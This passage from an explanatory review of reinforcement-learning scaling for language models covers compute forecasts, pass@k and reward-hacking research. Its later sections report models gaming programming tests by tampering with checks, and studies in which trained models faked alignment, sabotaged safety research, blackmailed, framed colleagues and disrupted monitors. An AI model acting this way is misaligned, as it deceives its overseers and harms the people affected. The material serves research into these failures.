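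The law also can't predict a drop in performance, because with B above zero and a ceiling above the starting score, its curve can only rise. Performance did drop in several of the study's runs. The starting recipe became unstable after roughly 3,500 GPU-hours, and the researchers' version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe did so after 6,000. The instability coincided with rollouts hitting the length limit before reaching an answer. Once 10% to 15% of rollouts were cut off, performance usually dropped and didn't recover by itself. ScaleRL kept the share below 5% for most of training, and the researchers recommend watching it as a warning sign.

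GSPO, another objective they tried, sometimes collapsed in the middle of a run. They looked for a bug but found no explanation. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the smaller model but not Scout. A developer who had fitted a curve to the healthy part of such a run would have had a confident forecast that gave no warning of the collapse.

### How to spend a fixed budget

A developer who trusts the forecast still has to decide how to use the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count the budget in rollouts and split it into three factors:

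C = Bp × n × M

Bp is the number of problems per update, n is the number of attempts (rollouts) per problem, and M is the number of updates. With 32 problems per update and a budget of 1,024,000 rollouts, a developer could make 8 attempts per problem and 4,000 updates, or 128 attempts per problem and 250 updates.

The researchers compared such choices in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of attempts per problem grows with the budget and then levels off. On problems that the base model already solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 attempts did best at the largest budgets, and 2,048 did no better. On problems that it solved at most one time in 16, the best number levelled off sooner, because with very many attempts per problem, most attempts went to problems that the model still could not solve.

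On the easier set, more attempts made the model more consistent, so it more often solved a problem in all four tries. On the harder set, they increased the number of problems it solved at least once in four tries.

A larger compute budget favoured more attempts per problem on all three models, but the specific numbers differed. Models levelled off at different points, and shrinking the training set from 6,000 problems to 500 reduced the best number of attempts from 512 to 256, beyond which the model overfitted. Penalties that stabilised training on the easier problems destabilised it on the harder ones. Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered, but they only tried values from 8 to 32, with the total batch size fixed. A developer can therefore expect the same general trend, but needs small runs on its own model and problems to find the best number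 of attempts.

A forecast of the average score would not identify the problems that the model gets worse at during training. In the experiments, a noticeable share of the easier problems ended training with a success rate near zero, even though the base model could sometimes solve each of them. Updates that helped with some problems had made the model worse at others. Larger groups reduced this effect but did not remove it.

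### A hundredfold forecast, in games

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind extrapolated much further, but with small game-playing agents. The games were Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, in which the player gathers resources, fights enemies and explores dungeons. They fitted their performance law to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations and tested it at 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest run.

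Average reward predicted larger runs poorly. In Starpilot, a line through the average rewards fitted the small runs but missed the larger one, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs. The researchers therefore rated the agents by Elo, the system used in chess. Every agent played the same set of levels, the higher score on each level counted as a win, and the win rates determined the ratings. The best rating at each amount of compute rose by a nearly constant 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase.

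At ten times the compute, the forecasts missed by about 41 and 45 rating points. At a hundred times, both were about 80 points too high, which is respectable for extrapolating that far. With that error, an agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the forecast were perfect. The largest Craftax agent reached 54.0% of the maximum score, while the previous published best was 20.6%, but it trained on 135 billion frames of play and the earlier agent on 4 billion.

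Elo only ranks agents against each other, so a developer who learns that the next model will beat the current one 80% of the time still doesn't know what the next model will be able to do.

In Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵, a pattern the overall trend hides. The researchers suspect that the agents first learned to fight, which is easy and earns some reward, and then learned to enter the dungeon, which earns more, and stopped fighting on the way there. Replacing one skill with another needs less capacity than learning both, so the smaller network, which had seen more of the game for the same compute, was ahead for a while. Because of such cases, Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law can hold for every RL environment.

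### Forecasts outside the training subject

Khatri and colleagues fitted and checked their curves on problems much like those in training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested their curves on other subjects. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone in one run and on mathematics and some programming in another. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of each run and continued both to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

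Forecasts for mathematics tests and for the average over five benchmarks stayed reliable over that distance. Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable because those scores moved more erratically. The average looked smooth partly because ups and downs on different tests cancelled out, so it was not good evidence that any one ability would follow the same curve.

The researchers compared the S-curve with a simpler law, a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which is the kind Meta has reported for its Muse Spark model. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, since a short piece of an S-curve is nearly straight, but the line keeps rising after the S-curve flattens. The mathematics run later followed the line more closely, while the mixed run flattened. Their theoretical analysis, which treats RL as shifting the model's preferences among reasoning strategies,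 also supports either law only over a limited range.

The fitted ceilings were unreliable. On MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, the run trained on mathematics alone scored 87.4% at step 200 and the run trained on the mixture scored 88.3%, but the fits gave them ceilings of 100% and 90.4%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the mixed run's ceiling was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. The data were not enough to determine the ceiling, since changing the units moved it by ten points. A regulator who used such a fit to promise that a model would stay below some level of capability could be proved wrong by another hundred steps of training.

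### Ord's estimate of what more compute will buy

Even when the gains from scaling RL are predictable, they can require large increases in compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord estimates that RL compute must rise 10,000-fold to bring the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference compute, which is the compute a finished model uses to reason when it answers.

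His main evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's launch of o1. As RL compute rose 100-fold, the model's AIME score went from about 33% to 66%. As inference compute rose 100-fold, the score went from about 20% to 80%. On a logarithmic scale of compute, the inference trend is nearly twice as steep, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain.

In a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3, the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, close to what Ord's rule implies. With about ten times as much RL compute as o1, o3 needs about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. This also fits the rule, since the square root of ten is about 3.2.

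Such increases were cheap only while RL was a tiny part of the total training cost. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total 5.5-fold. Ord reads a chart from xAI as showing that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. He thought the other leading companies were not far behind, and that they could afford one or two more such increases. He estimated that a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL compute, though that figure combines several rough conversions.

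Later models only partly support Ord's estimate. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on two benchmarks, which would fit a further tenfold increase in RL. But Ord infers that increase from the drop in tokens, so the comparison can't also confirm his estimate.

The 2026 experiments on Qwen are a more independent check. Ord's rule implies a gain of about 15 points on AIME for each tenfold increase in RL compute. Converted to gains per tenfold increase, the straight lines that Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted rise by 13 and 22 points on AIME 2024 and by 9 and 11 points on AIME 2025. The runs were short and used a fairly small open model, but their slopes fall on both sides of Ord's figure.

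With ScaleRL's standard values, by contrast, the model goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain while compute rises only 4.2-fold (16 to the power 1/B), and its score then flattens at 0.61. A small model that keeps training on the same problems presumably runs out of things to learn from them, whereas OpenAI could use new problems and stronger base models as it moved from o1 to o3. Ord's long straight line may therefore depend on changes that a chart of compute does not show. His estimate also largely assumes a fixed training method, but the precision fix in ScaleRL raised one recipe's ceiling by nine points with hardly any extra compute.

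Frontier models have kept improving since Ord wrote, but this doesn't show whether he was right. He expected another jump or two, and the improvement could have come from RL, longer reasoning, better pretraining or better recipes. An outsider would need the developers' unpublished compute figures to separate these causes.

### What a score forecast leaves out

All of these laws predict a score. In the ScaleRL study, that score is measured on problems held out at random from the training collection, and Khatri and colleagues leave a full account of generalisation outside the scope of their work. Scores on AIME generally rose along with scores on the held-out problems. But in runs with small batches, results on outside mathematics benchmarks stopped improving early, while the score on the held-out mathematics problems continued to rise.

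The curves are even less informative about how a model behaves. Suppose two models each pass 60% of a set of programming tasks. One writes correct programs, and the other has learned to exploit gaps in the tests on a tenth of the tasks. Both could have reached 60% along the same smooth curve, with the same A, B and Cmid, because R(C) counts only the tests passed.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test, which produces a score that a developer could plot against compute. With a curve that fit earlier models' scores well, OpenAI might have forecast how many of the test's challenges the agents would solve, but it could not have used that curve to predict whether they would stay inside the test while solving them.

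## Does training add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Besides fitting score curves, a developer can study the base model before the RL run begins. If RL only selects among things the base model can already do, researchers could sample the base model many times and look for dangerous abilities and habits in advance. They would learn much less from this sampling if RL creates new abilities. Since early 2025, researchers have argued over whether it does, mostly using open models small enough for a university to train.

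### Pass@k

The dispute turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Researchers average it over all the problems in a test. The average pass@1 is the ordinary test score. At large k, the average approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all, which researchers call its coverage.

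On a hypothetical test of ten problems, the base model solves each problem with probability 5%. After RL, the model solves each of eight problems with probability 90% and never solves the other two.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 4 | 19% | 80% |
| 16 | 56% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 80% |

RL has made this model far more useful, because few people want to read 256 answers to find the right one. It has also left the model unable to solve two problems that it could solve before.

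Pass@k can't distinguish a problem a model can't solve from one it solves very rarely. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, which gives it a pass@1024 of about 10%. If RL raises the success rate to one in 100, pass@1024 rises to almost 100%. RL has only made the model a hundred times more likely to solve a problem it could already solve, but the change in pass@1024 looks like a new ability.

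### When base models overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The comparison used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a training run the researchers did themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

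With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number through bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was valid. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a model can hardly pass a full set of software tests by guessing.

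The researchers also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The base model predicted the RL model's answers about as well as it predicted the more typical of its own, so they concluded that RL had added no new reasoning paths. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model, and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer, so a few unlikely but decisive steps would barely raise it. For example, if the base model gives 96% of the tokens a 95% chance and the other 4% only a 5% chance, the perplexity is 1.18, close to the minimum of 1.

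Other kinds of training can raise coverage. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's. Imitation can show a model solutions it would never have found, whereas RL can only reinforce solutions the model itself produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that RL therefore gets no signal from the problems that most need new reasoning, and claims that a better-chosen sequence of training problems can overcome this limit.

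Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether more RL would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. A month later, in *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training did broaden coverage. The two results can be reconciled because coverage can hardly rise on tasks where the base model solves nearly everything within a thousand attempts, but has plenty of room to rise on tasks where it almost always fails.

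### How much of the improvement is noise

Many of these comparisons use small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each and found that changing only the random seed could shift scores on small tests by as much as 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to eight points.

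Published models were retested under uniform conditions, with ten runs each on the small tests. Most of the models made by applying RL to a small model already trained on R1's answers showed no significant gain. Earlier reports had claimed gains of 10 to 15 points for one set of such models, Open-RS. DeepScaleR was an exception. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, while its starting model scored 28.7% and 22.3%.

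RL applied directly to base models produced gains, but some were narrow. Oat-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024 but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025. Models that imitated a stronger model's reasoning held their gains better on AIME 2025, consistent with what Yue and colleagues found about imitation.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of coverage after RL, but they looked only at k up to 10, so their result doesn't contradict the crossovers at larger k. In the invented test above, for example, the base model doesn't overtake the RL-trained model until the 32nd attempt.

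### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied only what earned the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain after 300 steps, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
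| Chance alone (half of all rollouts, picked at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability it showed on the test after training. The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. OLMo gained significantly only from correct rewards.

Shao and colleagues trace part of the difference to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, even though it can't run the code. About 65% of its answers included code before training, and over 90% did afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. If training had raised the share with code to 90% and changed nothing else, the score would have risen to 57.6%, a gain of about eight points. Even a share of 100% would have added only 11.5 points, so at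 least some of the 21.4 points must have come from something else.

The study's February 2026 revision explains how random rewards could strengthen a habit. Random advantages should cancel out on average, but the clip function described earlier treats common and rare tokens differently. If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper bound of 1.2 times that probability, because it would exceed 100%. The upper bound therefore never stops an increase, while the lower bound stops a decrease once the probability falls to 72%. For a token with a probability of 2%, both bounds can take effect. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping can amplify whatever the model already tended to do.

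Other researchers doubt that clipping is the main cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, describes evidence that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 could reconstruct only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch Qwen from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Results on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, support this explanation. Weak and meaningless rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

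*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training problems don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen's training. That helps rule out contaminated training problems, but a model can still have memorised the test. A stronger challenge comes from experiments on other model families. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on strings of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1. The training text contained no problems to memorise, so the instruction seems to have been enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

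A different prompt can sometimes bring out an existing ability without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the spurious-rewards researchers, reports that a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Testing a base model for dangerous abilities with a single standard prompt could therefore miss many of them.

### How much better sampling recovers

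If RL only makes a model more likely to give answers it already favours, a better way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results, shifting probability toward the likeliest answers.

Power sampling raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, whereas the usual way of making a model more conservative does this to each token separately. Suppose token A leads to one answer with an overall probability of 40%, and token B leads to three answers with 20% each. With a power of 2, the usual method weights A by 0.4² and B by 0.6², so it starts with B 69% of the time. Power sampling weights A by 0.4² and B by 3 × 0.2², so it starts with A 57% of the time. It favours a first token that leads to one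 strong answer over one that leads to several weak ones.

There are too many possible answers to list, so the method approximates the result. The model writes a block of text, goes back to a random point, and rewrites everything after it. Whether the new version is kept depends on how the probabilities the base model assigns to the two versions compare. The method repeats this process ten times per block and never checks whether the answer is right.

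On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to RL's 78.5%. Ordinary conservative sampling reached 69.0%, so much of the apparent gain from RL came from comparing it with a base model sampled too randomly. On a programming test, power sampling scored 57.3% and RL scored 53.7%, though the RL model had trained only on mathematics. Power sampling generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

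Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with conservative ordinary sampling on Qwen3-4B. Power sampling recovered 18% of the gain from RL on MATH-500 and gave no consistent benefit on AIME, where its long answers more often became repetitive or never reached a conclusion. On hard problems, a high probability under the base model is apparently a poor indicator that an answer is right.

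### The few choices that RL changes

Zhang and colleagues also ran the base model and its RL-trained version side by side, comparing their preferred next tokens at every step. Where the two agreed, they sampled from the base model. Where they disagreed, they used the RL model's choice. The models disagreed on about 4% of tokens, or some 250 in an average answer of 6,200. The researchers tested this hybrid and several simpler changes on 120 AIME problems:

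| Method | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| RL model's top choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

Changing 4% of the base model's tokens recovered about 90% of the gain from RL. The RL model usually begins with "Alright", and making the base model begin with that word recovered a third of the gain. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" made it perform much worse, even though the RL model writes the word almost six times per answer, so the skill evidently depends in large part on when the model stops to check.

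In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary differences in wording, and less than 3% were opening or reflective words. The base model's confidence often indicated where RL would change its choice of token, but not which token it should choose.

The hybrid also solved more problems within 256 attempts (pass@256), at 67.5% compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be chance, but its lead over the RL model is less likely to be. RL had therefore taught choices that were useful on more problems than the RL model solved. The detailed experiments used a single small model, so the proportions may differ in other models.

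### Training as selection among strategies

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues found that RL can raise or lower coverage. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a task on which Qwen rarely succeeded at first, this training raised its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made its coverage on CodeContests, a set of competition programming tasks, change in the opposite direction.

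Effects outside mathematics were just as hard to predict. After training on the same data, both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

The researchers had a language model sort Qwen's answers to 240 questions by strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification. Across 16 answers per question, the base model used an average of 3.24 strategies and the RL model used 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, and the RL model used one of these in all 16 answers.

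The RL model also used strategies that the base model had not, and these appeared in 12.7% of its answers. On another programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL model's answers used binary search, a much faster method. This is weaker evidence of new ability than it seems, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

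Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. RL favours the strategies that worked on training problems. On a new problem, the model favours the set S of strategies with the most support from similar training problems. After long training with a very weak KL penalty, the probability of a strategy z in that set is

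P(z after RL) = P(z before RL) / P(S before RL)

and every other strategy has a probability of zero. Suppose the base model approaches a new problem by search 50% of the time, by algebra 30% and by symmetry 20%, and similar training problems favoured search and algebra. After RL, the probabilities are 62.5%, 37.5% and zero. If only algebra solves the new problem, the model has improved a little. If only symmetry does, the model has lost its ability to solve it. Had training favoured symmetry alone, a 20% success rate would have become 100%.

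The theory explains better transfer, forgetting, and both increases and decreases in coverage without requiring any new strategies. But it assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it can't show that real training never adds new ones. It also greatly simplifies the network, for instance by holding constant the features that determine which problems the network treats as similar.

Even if the theory is right, predicting the result of training would require studying the base model and knowing which strategies the training tasks reward and which new situations the model treats as similar to those tasks. The opposite results for Qwen and Gemma suggest that nobody can yet determine this from the training data.

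### From small models to frontier runs

The narrowing of strategies probably also occurs in frontier runs, because RL rewards whatever already succeeds. It is much less certain that the base model limits the abilities RL can produce. Shao and colleagues restricted their claim to the compute used in open-source training, and Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit. Frontier developers now use both. A model that runs a program and reads the output can choose its next step using information that the base model never had.

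Developers also pass abilities from one model to the next. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on reasoning from its R1 series, and Yue and colleagues found that this kind of imitation does expand coverage. Even if each RL run only brings out existing abilities, a developer can collect the rare successes, train the next base model on them, and run RL again. After several rounds, the newest model could solve problems far too hard for the first.

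In 2026, frontier systems solved previously unsolved mathematical problems. Memorised test answers can't easily explain this, since nobody had published solutions. But it doesn't show that RL created the ability, because these systems also had stronger pretraining and much more time to reason than the small open models. Giving their base models the same problems and a very large number of attempts would test whether the ability was already there. The leading developers have not published such a comparison.

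For long tasks, the distinction between adding an ability and bringing one out may not matter much. Suppose a proof needs 200 correct choices in a row and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If RL raises the rate for each choice to 99%, the model will succeed about 13% of the time. RL has then made a practically impossible proof achievable without adding any step that the base model couldn't take.

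The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn by testing the base model for dangerous behaviour. If the base model does something harmful once in 100,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of catching it. A run the size of R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million rollouts, would produce the behaviour about 53 times even if training never made it more common. Each time it earned a high score, the update would make it more likely. To find it first, the developer would have to sample the base model on the same tasks, nearly as heavily as the run does, and recognise the behaviour while it was still rare.

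## How rewarded shortcuts spread to other behaviour

RL makes a rare behaviour common only if the behaviour scores well, so which behaviours spread depends on what the scoring program accepts. These programs, often called checkers or verifiers, usually test something simpler than what the developer wants. For example, a programming environment might run ten tests. A model can pass them by writing a correct program, by writing one that recognises the ten inputs and returns the expected outputs, or by making the program exit before any test can fail. The developer wants only the correct program, but all three earn the same reward.

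*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), whose initials stand for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, divides rollouts into correct, hacked and rejected ones. The average reward is then

average reward = P(correct) + P(hacked)

Suppose a model at first solves 40% of its tasks properly and hacks 1%, for an average reward of 0.41. Later it solves 30% and hacks 40%. The reward has risen to 0.70 while the share of proper solutions has fallen by a quarter. A developer who watched only the reward would think the run was going well.

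### How an exploit takes over

Suppose a model tries some exploit in 0.1% of its rollouts, which means odds of 1 to 999, and each update raises those odds by 10%. After n updates the odds are

odds = 1.1^n / 999

The exploit reaches half of all rollouts when its odds reach 1. That takes ln 999 / ln 1.1, or about 72.5, updates, so the exploit passes half at the 73rd.

| Updates | Share of rollouts that use the exploit |
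|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 10.5% |
| 73 | 51% |
| 100 | 93% |

About 1 rollout in 100 uses the exploit at update 25, and half do by update 73. Making the exploit rarer at the start helps little. If the model initially used it in 1 rollout in 10,000, that would delay the halfway point by only 24 updates, which is short compared with the 10,400 updates in R1-Zero's run.

In a real run, the growth rate varies. Because GRPO gives a rare success an especially large advantage, exploits spread fastest on tasks where honest attempts fail. Growth also depends on chance, because an update can't reinforce an exploit that the model didn't sample. With 512 rollouts per update, an exploit that appears in 0.1% of rollouts is missing from about 60% of batches.

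In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the onset of hacking in 325 real runs that trained small Qwen models on programming tasks with a known loophole. They defined the onset as the first update at which at least half of the rollouts hack. The starting rate of hacking alone did not determine the onset, and some models that hacked more often at the start took much longer to reach half than models that hacked less. The order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task and the learning rate all changed the timing, which also differed between repeated runs of the same recipe.

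They then built a simulator that gives each task three probabilities, for correct, hacked and other rollouts. After each simulated batch, it updates these probabilities using multipliers and added terms that depend on the whole batch, so a hack on one task can make hacking more likely on the rest. The example above uses only a fixed multiplier. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes not used in the fitting. Its predictions of the typical onset of hacking were off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the target recipe were off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much between runs that five is a small sample.

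The simulator also helped Deng and colleagues find an order of tasks that let training continue nearly twice as long before hacking took over. They found that moving from easy tasks to hard ones made hacking worse, and that more attempts per task made it start sooner. Both findings are awkward for developers, who have good reason to move to harder tasks as a model improves and to use more attempts when they have larger budgets.

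This forecasts behaviour, which a curve fitted to scores can't do, and it carried over from a smaller model to a larger one. But the researchers knew the loopholes and could detect their use, and the target runs used the same pool of tasks as the reference runs. A developer can't fit such a simulator to an exploit that nobody has noticed.

### Where the exploit comes from

Researchers disagree about how much RL contributes to hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, RL still works well with a faulty checker, even one with up to 20% noise, and any hacking comes from the base model. In the other, RL amplifies hacking that is barely present at first.

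The accounts are easier to reconcile when random checker mistakes are distinguished from systematic ones. Random mistakes favour no particular trick, but if the same trick triggers a mistake on every task, the model can learn to use it habitually. In the experiments, hacking increased as the checker's errors became more universal across tasks, but this increase disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model. Sharing one set of weights across all the tasks lets an exploit spread between them.

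*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that a small share of hacking examples in earlier training can lead to widespread hacking after RL. In its environment, a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or hack the reward by tampering with the test. The researchers first trained models to imitate examples, about 1.2% of which showed hacking. During RL, the reward then rose while the share of correct solutions collapsed, and the models also exploited ordinary programming tests that were not part of this training. Both stages contributed, since imitation introduced the hacking and RL amplified it.

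Better graders reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two models as graders of medical and scientific answers. The weaker model agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. With the weaker grader, reward rose sharply, but the improvement as judged by the panel was much smaller and soon levelled off. The stronger grader reduced this gap, but throughout training it kept giving credit that the panel would have refused.

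### Anthropic's experiment

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests can also learn broader misconduct. Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that follows from narrow training. Betley and colleagues had found it earlier that year, when models trained to write insecure code without warning the user began to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects.

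The Anthropic researchers tested whether ordinary RL could have the same effect. They told a model about methods of cheating on programming tests, either in the system prompt (standing instructions placed before a task) or by training it further on made-up documents describing them. They then ran RL in programming environments from Anthropic's production training in which these methods worked.

The models learned to hack their programming tasks, and their behaviour also changed on tests unrelated to programming. They pretended to share their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious users, although the programming tasks had not rewarded any of this.

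Inoculation prompting worked better than the other remedies. The developer adds an instruction during RL that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to hack, but the misconduct doesn't spread, presumably because a model with permission to hack isn't breaking a rule, so training doesn't push it toward becoming a system that breaks rules. Later training on human preferences worked less well, as the model still misbehaved in some contexts.

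### Attempts to repeat it

Outside researchers have no access to Anthropic's models or production environments, so they rebuilt the experiment with open ones. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The system prompt hinted at the hacks. Within 24 updates, the models that learned to hack were doing so almost every time.

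The researchers then gave the models a set of misalignment tests. In one, the model can blackmail someone to stop the launch of a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, a trading assistant can expand its own programme by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. An automated auditor also ran 101 scenarios designed to elicit bad behaviour. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, and it stayed close to the level of those runs when the researchers used inoculation prompting.

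The UK AI Security Institute had less consistent results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to hack under most settings, but the misconduct varied a great deal. The table gives some of the most misaligned runs with hints, and all the runs that learned to hack from documents alone:

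| Model | How it learned of the hacks | Average misalignment over six tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Hints | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Hints | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Hints | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
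| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the most misaligned of these runs, a single test accounts for more than four-fifths of the average. The documents also make the results harder to interpret, because they made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any RL. In runs that accidentally combined documents and hints, GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned after learning to hack.

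The two replications also got different results when they tested inoculation prompting as a remedy. Jose and Stastny found that it worked well, while Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. This may be partly because the Institute's models had less misalignment to prevent. The experiments establish that learning to hack can make a model worse in other ways, but not that it usually does, and nobody can yet predict which models it will affect.

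### When a remedy hides the problem

A remedy that appears to work may do so only on the kinds of prompts developers test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o by imitation on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. With 90% insecure code in the mixture, 25.0% of answers were misaligned, and with 20%, 22.3% were.

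The cue can look innocuous. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conduct, but the code-related cue still triggered misconduct. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness, since prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring back the misconduct even when they meant the opposite.

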